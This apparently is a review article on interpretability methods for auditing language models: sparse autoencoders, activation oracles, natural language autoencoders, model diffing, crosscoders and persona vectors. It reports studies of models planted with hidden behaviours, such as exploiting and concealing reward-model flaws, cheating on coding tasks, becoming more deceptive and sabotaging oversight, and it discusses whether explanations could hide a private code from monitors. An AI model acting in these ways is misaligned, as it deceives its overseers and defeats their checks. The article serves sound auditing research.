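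When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. But the lens can only show concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced some of the noise to token positions that distort the average. Their version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate J for each cluster and largely drops the clusters that give poor lists. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

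### Sparse autoencoders

Both lenses describe an activation in the model's own vocabulary, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a new vocabulary for describing it. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from it. An SAE's code has many more entries than the activation has numbers, but training keeps nearly all the entries at zero for any given activation. Each entry corresponds to a direction, called a feature.

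Researchers use so many features because of the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents more concepts than its activations have numbers, so the concepts overlap and each number helps represent many of them (summarised in Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

For an activation h, the SAE computes a strength for each feature, f₁, f₂ and so on, none of them negative. It rebuilds the activation as ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where d₁, d₂ and so on are the features' directions. In the standard version, training minimises this loss:

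loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term penalizes the total strength of the features, with weight λ.

A dictionary for two-number activations might have three features: sugar, with direction (1, 0); advertising, with direction (0, 1); and Fanta, with direction (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) can be written exactly as either 3 × sugar + 4 × advertising or 5 × Fanta. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second, which uses a single feature.

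The loss does not specify what each feature represents, so a person or a language model has to name the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which each one is strongest and writing down what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld call this the slowest and least reliable stage. The usual test of a label is how well it predicts the feature's strength on other texts. If every text about Fanta in the collection were an advertisement, "Fanta" and "soft-drink advertising" would pass this test equally well, and the wrong label would fail only when tested on a different collection.

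The dictionary also depends on the SAE's training text. If that text never mentioned Fanta, a Fanta direction would not reduce the loss, so training would not lead the SAE to learn one. The SAE would then describe (3, 4) as sugar and advertising, and nothing in its output would show the auditor that anything was missing.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a model deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers, such as a tendency to score recipes higher if they include chocolate. They trained an SAE on general text and found a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting the scoring system. In earlier work, auditing agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model and failed with one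 trained without them.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions in ordinary English about a model's activations. It is a copy of that model, fine-tuned to accept activations along with text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the oracle the number of the layer the activations came from, a few placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They rescale the activations under study to the length of the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, then add the two together after the oracle's second layer.

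Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with known answers:

- questions about the assistant's instructions, such as what tone it has to use, with activations from conversations in which a system prompt set the tone;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive;
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens just before or just after the ones that produced the activations.

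The last kind needs no labelling, so any collection of text can supply more of it. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion.

The oracles were not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, but they could still read some of what fine-tuning had added. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. They also fine-tuned models on invented biographies and prompted them with only a person's name. The oracles were then asked about that person's favourite food or sport, and they answered correctly about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

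These answers were mostly wrong, and an oracle's wrong answers come with no warning because it was never trained to express doubt. Even a right answer can mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, in which case the auditor learns nothing beyond what the transcript already shows. The paper's proposed improvements include better training conversations and using activations from several layers at once.

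Leading questions cause another kind of error. If an auditor asks, "Does the model think the user is Russian?", the question itself suggests a plausible answer. The oracle is a language model that is good at producing plausible answers, so a "yes" may come from the question and not from the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10%. In one test, they asked about a request on bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. Their very simple training recipe probably made such errors more common.

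### Natural language autoencoders

A description that nobody prompted would be stronger evidence. But researchers cannot train a model to write such descriptions from examples, because nobody knows the right description of an activation. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, avoids the need for examples by scoring each description on whether another model can rebuild the activation from it.

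A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and writes four or five short passages about the activation. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passages, and a learned linear adjustment turns its own activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original, ĥ. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls this a round trip from activation to text and back.

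Both copies are trained to reduce the same loss, the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over many activations. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (the NLA's average error) / (the average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

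Training has two stages. The first is a supervised warm start, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used because an ordinary language model has never received a middle-layer activation as input, and early verbalisers wrote nonsense. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. They then fine-tuned the verbaliser to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. At this stage, the verbaliser is imitating Claude's guesses about what a model might be processing.

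The second stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Training makes the explanations with smaller reconstruction errors more likely, while the reconstructor trains on the same explanations. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing fairly close to the style it had after the warm start. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

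Training and running an NLA both take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. A finished NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so it is impractical to cover a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens.

The basic NLA also reads only one layer, and the information an auditor wants may be in another. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built a version for the small open model Qwen3-8B. This version takes in activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. With some further training on accuracy, it did better than the basic version on most of their tests.

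### Could the explanations contain a hidden code?

The loss rewards any text that helps the reconstructor, whether or not people can read it. The two models could in principle develop a private code that carries the information in the order of the passages or in odd word choices, regardless of what the text appears to mean. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving.

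Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering explanations in ways that preserve their meaning. They shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE a lot, but that also removes content.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached the same conclusion with a released natural language autoencoder (NLA). When an unrelated model rewrote an explanation, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the distance to the reconstruction from a different activation's explanation. The NLAs tested so far seem to carry their information in the ordinary meaning of the words, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough training would eventually produce a code.

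### How much of an explanation is true?

NLA explanations have given auditors useful leads, including one that pointed to the faulty data that made a Claude model answer English questions in Russian. They also contain a great many false statements, called confabulations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on ordinary texts, then had another model split the explanations into separate claims and check each against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, and claims about quotations and other details had low accuracy. One explanation correctly identified a text's subject as Korean historical records but also mentioned a particular chronicle that the text never named.

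The researchers compared the explanation of a text's last token with those of the tokens just before it, and also found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred. They therefore look for recurring themes when they read explanations, and give little weight to a detail that appears once.

They also deleted claims one at a time to measure how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing a true claim generally hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. The difference suggested that more training should gradually remove the false claims, but in their runs the share of false claims stayed about the same.

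Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) got a worse result in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. When they retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs released by Anthropic. In the table, a claim counts as unsupported if the text contradicts it or gives no basis for it. The last column shows how often another model, reading only the explanation, picked the text's true continuation from ten options.

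| Model the NLA reads | Unsupported claims | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

An explanation can evidently be very informative even when most of its claims have no support. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, a text identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of a singer whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave someone's real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but a reader still learns that the text reveals a person's real name and roughly how that name sounds. This information helps the reconstructor, so training rewards the explanation.

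Šekrst and Geld's main objection to the method is that a good reconstruction shows only that an explanation contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. Lek and colleagues mention a supporting experiment by Zhang and Turner, in which NLAs with different warm starts rebuilt activations about equally well but produced explanations that differed in plausibility.

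Denamganaï measured the gap directly by using the reconstructor to compare explanations. It ranked the explanation of the right activation above explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was identical except for one false claim, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With just 35 such pairs, that is about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. A person reading the explanation would have less information than the reconstructor did, because they cannot see the original activation.

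All these tests concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. An auditor usually wants to know about the model itself, such as whether it is planning to deceive the user, and a transcript can't settle that. Claims about the model could be more or less reliable than the invented names.

For the last 50 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing had another model reward claims that the text confirmed and penalise claims that the text contradicted. This made the explanations substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task so that the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that would fit an explanation. This slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

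Training for longer does not solve the problem. All of Bazzani and Mossing's test scores rose during the first 100 steps, but some later fell, including the one measuring how well the explanations revealed the period when a book was written. They guess that such facts contribute little to the reconstruction and that training replaces them with details that contribute more.

The same study has some of the best evidence that explanations can contain information a model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a book's period, a blogger's age or an essay writer's native language, phrasing each question in 32 ways. With almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with either source.

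### Steering as a causal check

A reading can be correct even if what it describes doesn't affect the model's behaviour. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes as expected from the reading. One way to do this is to add a vector to the activation, which is called steering.

Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the labels had been wrong, the researchers would have had no reason to expect that answer.

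Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test with an NLA. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the model's activity at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had chosen its rhyme before starting the second line.

They tested this in four steps:

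1. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, which gave two activations.
3. They subtracted the first from the second to get a direction, Δ, that stands for the edit.
4. They added this direction to the model's real activation h at the line break and let the model continue:

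new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the push relative to the size of the activation. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some failed attempts produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the model had not simply switched to a new plan.

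Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 when the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan. A failed intervention therefore does not prove that a reading is wrong. The plan may be stored mainly in another layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too rough.

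Even a successful steering test may not show that the model had planned a rhyme, because any vector that stands for "mouse" might make it say "mouse". To address this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran another test in which the edit did not name the desired output. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations and steered with the difference. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did when they steered with a random vector. The setup is fragile, and they could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

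They concluded that the explanation had captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences which number the model chooses, but argue that it might represent the wording of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. Steering would change the output in the same way in each case.

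## What does comparing a model before and after training reveal?

A tool that reads one model's activations picks up everything the model represents, most of which dates from pretraining. To find out what fine-tuning changed, an auditor can run the models from before and after it on the same text and look only at the differences. Researchers call this model diffing.

Finding what fine-tuning changed should be easier than finding everything the model has learned, since earlier research suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities the model already had. Both versions of the Fanta model represent sugar, advertising and Fanta, so a description of either one's activations might mention all three. Only a comparison would show that Fanta became more prominent after training. However, the auditor also needs the earlier model, which companies often don't release.

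### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder and colleagues built a simple diffing method, the Activation Difference Lens, which requires no knowledge of the fine-tuning data:

1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and save the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each text.
2. At each token, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions. This gives five vectors.
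4. Translate each vector into a list of tokens.
5. Steer the fine-tuned model with each vector while it answers ordinary requests, and read what it writes.

Averaging the differences removes whatever is specific to one text. Suppose the differences for three texts are (1.2, 0.5), (0.8, −0.7) and (1.0, 0.2). Their average is (1.0, 0). The second number rose in two texts and fell in the other, so its changes cancel out, while the first rose in all three. The lens therefore detects changes that appear in almost any text. A behaviour that occurs only after a rare trigger would probably have little effect on the average.

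For step 4, Minder and colleagues used the logit lens and a second tool, Patchscope, which worked better. Patchscope gives the fine-tuned model a short prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the difference vector, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a word that the vector stands for. The prompt's own words can also appear in the answer, so they used three prompts with different words and kept only tokens that ranked high in all three.

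The steering step used 20 fixed requests, including one for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A search found the strongest steering that kept the model's writing coherent.

### A love of cats, learned from numbers

One of the models was a Qwen2.5-7B student that had acquired a preference for cats from a teacher model's number sequences. Neither those sequences nor the web texts used for the lens had anything to do with cats, but "cat" still ranked fifth in the list of tokens, "tiger" ninth and "kitty" tenth. An arrow and a line break ranked at the top, probably because the Patchscope prompt contains many of them.

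Steering gave the same impression, turning the joke about the barista into "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". An auditing agent received these results but could not question the model. It correctly concluded that the model had learned to love cats. This is a single case, though, and Minder and colleagues knew of no other public model that had reliably acquired a preference this way.

### What the lens adds for an auditing agent

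The full test covered 33 models with planted behaviours, built on seven open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, such as made-up rules for baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and the last was the cat model.

An agent running on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. A grader given the answer scored the agent's description from 1 to 5. For the cake model, naming the topic earned a 2, and higher grades required mentioning particular false facts, such as baking at 450 degrees. The table shows the share of models on which the agent's average grade over five runs reached each level.

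| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The black-box agent could also compare the two models, because each prompt went to both, but it saw only their answers. The lens was much better at revealing the topic of the training than its details, and the agent that used it still usually missed most of the specific facts.

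The lens also worked when the final model was compared with a version from much earlier in training. For five false facts in two models, Minder and colleagues used the version from before any chat training. The difference between the versions reflected all of the developer's chat training as well as the false facts, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

### Is the trace only overfitting?

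It is odd that 40,000 documents about one false fact should outweigh a developer's entire chat training. Minder and colleagues suspected that overfitting was the cause. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict the documents slightly better by giving cake-related words a higher probability in any text.

They tested this by resetting the fine-tuned model's activations to the original model's values, but only along the direction of the average difference. With the difference (1.0, 0) from the example above, the reset would restore the first number and leave the second unchanged. The reset made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, but it made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text. This pattern is consistent with overfitting, since the constant expectation helps with the training documents and hurts elsewhere.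 The Gemma model also got slightly worse on web text, about as much as when the researchers reset unrelated directions.

As expected, more varied training data weakened the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it substantially. When the researchers mixed the two in equal amounts, every agent failed, with average grades no higher than 2. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well after mixing, but the Qwen and Gemma models lost much less of what they had learned. Evidently, a model can keep a planted belief while most of the trace disappears.

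The lens showed little or no trace of ordinary chat training. Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models and saw no clear trace in two of them. In the third, the lens produced seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at only one position, and it was unclear whether they meant anything. The trace was faint in three image-reading models that other researchers had adapted to medicine, food and remote sensing, but the agent could still sometimes describe their training.

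The 91% therefore applies to models with narrow, uniform training data, and it would be a mistake to expect a similar figure from an audit of a commercial assistant. Minder and colleagues draw the same conclusion and advise anyone who builds planted-behaviour models to mix in as much unrelated data as possible, provided the model still learns the behaviour. Their earlier post, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, leaves open whether emergent misalignment and subliminal learning depend partly on this constant bias. If they do, the trace is part of how those behaviours work and not just a side effect of careless training.

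### Comparing the models' predictions

Some of what the lens misses in mixed training still shows up in the models' output scores. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token, before the scores are converted to probabilities. For example, fine-tuning might have raised the score of "Fanta" after "The weather today is" from −6 to −4. Neither version of the Fanta model would write the word there, so nobody would notice the change from the models' text.

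Their method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts. It then reports the tokens that appear most often across these 30,000 lists. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. An agent given these tokens also got better grades. So the lens failed on mixed data partly because of its own limitations.

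Kocher and colleagues also tried a harder target, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward and then trained to hide them. The top tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs and included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and several chemical elements. Which beliefs they revealed depended on the text used. Spanish text produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and a set of maths problems revealed a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

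The researchers could match tokens to beliefs because they had the list of beliefs. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" would know to ask about chocolate, but would still have to discover that the model adds it to recipes where it doesn't belong. Tokens such as "math" and "Tech", which the researchers also counted as matches, would help much less. The method can separate mixed topics to some extent. In a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments, it sorted the tokens into a baking group, a coding group and others. One of these other groups contained capitalised fragments from the headings of the synthetic documents.

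A related method exaggerates the change until it shows in the model's writing. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* computes new scores at every token and writes text from them:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

In the earlier two-drink example, fine-tuning raised Fanta's score from 1.0 to 1.7, while Sprite's stayed at 1.3. With α = 2, Fanta's amplified score is 1.7 + 2 × 0.7 = 3.1, which raises its probability from 60% to 86%. Amplification could make a tendency that normally appears once in thousands of answers common enough to notice. Kocher and colleagues point out that a very unlikely token may need such a large α that the text becomes incoherent before the token appears.

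### Crosscoders

Token lists are good at naming topics and poor at describing behaviour. SAE features can stand for something more abstract, such as a refusal or a sarcastic tone. But separate SAEs for the two models would learn different dictionaries, with no easy way to match the entries. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for both models. It computes a single strength for each feature and uses it to rebuild both activations:

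ĥ(base) = f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + …

ĥ(chat) = f₁d₁(chat) + f₂d₂(chat) + …

Each feature has one direction in the base model and one in the chat model. If its direction in the base model has zero length, the feature contributes nothing to that model's activations, so it looks like a concept that chat training introduced.

A concept that looks exclusive to the chat model may also be used by the base model, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. The standard crosscoder's training loss includes a penalty for the length of each direction. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.04 to the base model's, with a feature strength of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1. Including the base model's contribution would reduce the squared error by 0.04² = 0.0016 but add 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004 to the penalty.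 Training therefore sets the base direction to zero, even though the base model uses the concept.

The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two features, one for each model. The total penalty is the same as for a single shared feature, so it does not discourage the split.

To catch both errors, the researchers measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature explained the base model's activations. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The standard crosscoder reported 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the check. A version that drops the length penalty and keeps only the strongest features did much better. Its chat-only features responded to harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings, among other things. About 40% of them were active mainly on the markers that separate the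 user's turn from the model's.

They then tested how much of the chat training the dictionary had captured. They replaced the base model's activations with versions that included the crosscoder's chat features, and let the chat model's remaining layers finish the computation. This closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens of a response, but only 59% over whole responses, where the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to rebuild closed slightly more. So the dictionary misses a good deal of what changed. It also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

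Dictionary size can also create apparent differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which researchers knew which factors were shared. A gap between shared and exclusive features appeared with 1,024 features for 700 factors but disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 factors.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes another approach, which separates the effect of the new data from the effect of the new weights. Researchers take an SAE from the base model and train it further in stages. They use activations from the base model processing the fine-tuning data, then from the fine-tuned model processing ordinary data, and finally from the fine-tuned model processing the fine-tuning data. A feature that emerges only in the last stage probably came from the fine-tuning.

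The standard crosscoder works poorly on narrow fine-tuning because the model changes so little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) trains a crosscoder to prioritise directions that differ between the two models. On ten models with planted behaviours, it beat methods based on SAEs and matched methods that learn no dictionary, so the extra training gave no clear advantage over simpler tools.

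Features may be the wrong unit for comparing a model before and after a long post-training run. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that training a model to reason changes it at a higher level than individual features. The researchers try to build the difference from components they understand, add it to the base model, and measure how much of the reasoning model's performance this recovers. Low recovery would mean that the training taught the model something these components can't express.

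### OpenAI's persona features

Learned features helped to explain why GPT-4o becomes broadly malicious after training on bad code or bad advice. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for part of its pretraining data, then used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment and averaged each feature's strength.
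2. They ranked the features by how much they had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that made it most misaligned.
4. They looked up the texts that activated those ten most strongly, to find out what they stood for.

The most powerful feature ranked only tenth by increase, so the steering step was essential. It responded to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get round a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The likely explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a bad character the model had already learned in pretraining, along with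 that character's other habits.

The feature also rose before behavioural tests showed any problem. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad ones. Misalignment appeared on their test when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially in both cases, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

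This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which feature to watch because they had selected it for its effect on this behaviour. A rise at 5% also doesn't prove that the model was secretly misaligned at that point. Better evidence comes from a model they trained to cheat on coding tasks. It also scored 0% on the main test and had a raised toxic persona feature, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

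They also ranked the features using only the models' activations on the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A patient auditor could have found them by reading the list, but the researchers don't know how well an auditor could identify the causes of misbehaviour without a test that already elicits it. They describe their case as a fairly easy audit because the behaviour was known and prominent and the fine-tuning run was short.

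Some features become more active simply because the model was trained on a lot of text about health or code. To account for this, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) fine-tunes a second model on harmless data from the same field. Comparing the misaligned model with this second model instead of the original removes the changes caused by the subject alone.

### Comparing only what the models write

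An auditor without access to either model's internals can give both models the same prompts and have a third model describe how the answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model do this for 1,000 real user prompts, group the differences it found and summarise each group. They compared the results with those of an SAE method that also needs only the answers. This method runs the answers through a separate "reader" model and identifies which of the reader's features are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's.

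The language model and the SAE method were about equally accurate on new prompts, but the language model's descriptions were usually more useful. For example, it would report that one model "uses tables" where the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. On a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

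Kempf and colleagues also compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model whose weights are not public. Both methods detected changes that Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with formatted equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. The Activation Difference Lens has detected little in broad revisions of this kind, although a change in formatting is much easier to detect than a hidden goal.

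Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They correctly identified that its answers had become shorter and less detailed, but this was a side effect of the training. The assumption hardly ever showed in the answers to these prompts, so no comparison of the answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals plausibly could have, but they did not test this.

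In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained pairs of models that performed almost identically on ordinary data, but one model in each pair had also learned a hidden harmful behaviour. A second team had to identify that model. On image-recognition networks, model diffing gave mixed results, but the second team picked the right network every time with attacks that used hints from the first team. On language models, neither black-box nor white-box methods were effective without some hint about the behaviour.

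## Can a model's internals show which data will change it?

Model diffing works only after training, but developers would prefer to know beforehand how a new dataset will change a model. The wording of the examples is a poor guide. Training on flattering answers may not change a model that already flatters its users, while training on lists of numbers can give a model a preference for owls. Several groups have therefore tried running the data through the model before training and measuring its internal activity.

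### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that stands for a character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Chen, Arditi and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2025. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it to 53 traits. It has four steps:

1. Describe the trait in ordinary words, and write system prompts that tell the model either to show it or to avoid it.
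2. Under both kinds of prompt, ask questions that give the model a chance to show the trait.
3. Average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of each response.
4. Subtract the average for responses without the trait from the average for responses with it.

The result is the trait's vector, v. The arithmetic is the same as for a simple probe, but the model writes its own examples. To check the vector, researchers steer the model with it and have another model score how strongly the answers show the trait.

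### The projection difference

Chen and colleagues also used these vectors to find training data that would push a model towards a trait. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for scoring one example:

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response in the training data, and y′ is the model's own response before training. Each a is the activation for that prompt and response. The score is positive if the training response lies further along the trait's direction than the model's own response.

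In the following example, v is (0.6, 0.8) and stands for sycophancy. All the numbers are invented.

| Training response | Its activation and projection | Projection of the model's own response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a weak poem a masterpiece | (3, 4): 5.0 | (2, 1): 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Encourages a nervous student | (4, 3): 4.8 | (4, 2.5): 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Bluntly corrects a wrong sum | (1, 0.5): 1.0 | (2, 1): 2.0 | −1.0 |

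The first projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0. The average difference is 0.8, so this dataset should make the model somewhat more sycophantic. Without the poem example, the average would be −0.3.

Generating the model's own responses takes time, so Kowal and colleagues also tried a "vector filter" that skips this step and uses only the projection of the training response. This filter would give the first two examples in the table almost equal scores, 5.0 and 4.8, even though the second would hardly change the model, which already encourages nervous students.

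### Does the score pick out the right data?

Kowal and colleagues tested both measures on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with two traits, "evil" and sycophancy. They used four datasets: bad medical advice, insecure code, misaligned opinions and maths solutions with mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the model and had a language model rate the trait from 0 to 100.

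Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole dataset. For example, a model trained on the full insecure-code dataset had an evil score of about 1, while one trained on a selected part of it scored roughly ten times higher.

The projection difference did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. It was less reliable for the faulty maths, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. This is a serious weakness, because a developer would be less likely to suspect the faulty maths than the bad medical advice.

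Influence functions, which estimate each example's effect from training gradients, worked better on such data but took 1,161 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 142 for the projection difference and 57 for the vector filter.

The vector filter also worked on real conversations. Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written chats of which 2–3% are toxic. The model's score on a conversation benchmark rose from 38 to 67, and its evil score rose from 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5% of examples the filter rated safest, the benchmark score was still 67 and the evil score was 0.8.

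Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* compares this kind of ranking with a language model's judgement. Preference training had made Olmo 2 models more willing to give harmful answers. The researchers ranked the preference data in several ways, removed the top 30,000 pairs or swapped their labels, and then repeated the training. Using a probe's ranking reduced harmful answers to 120 test prompts more than using a language-model judge's ranking did, so the activations evidently contained useful information that the judge missed.

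### Describing a dataset by its features

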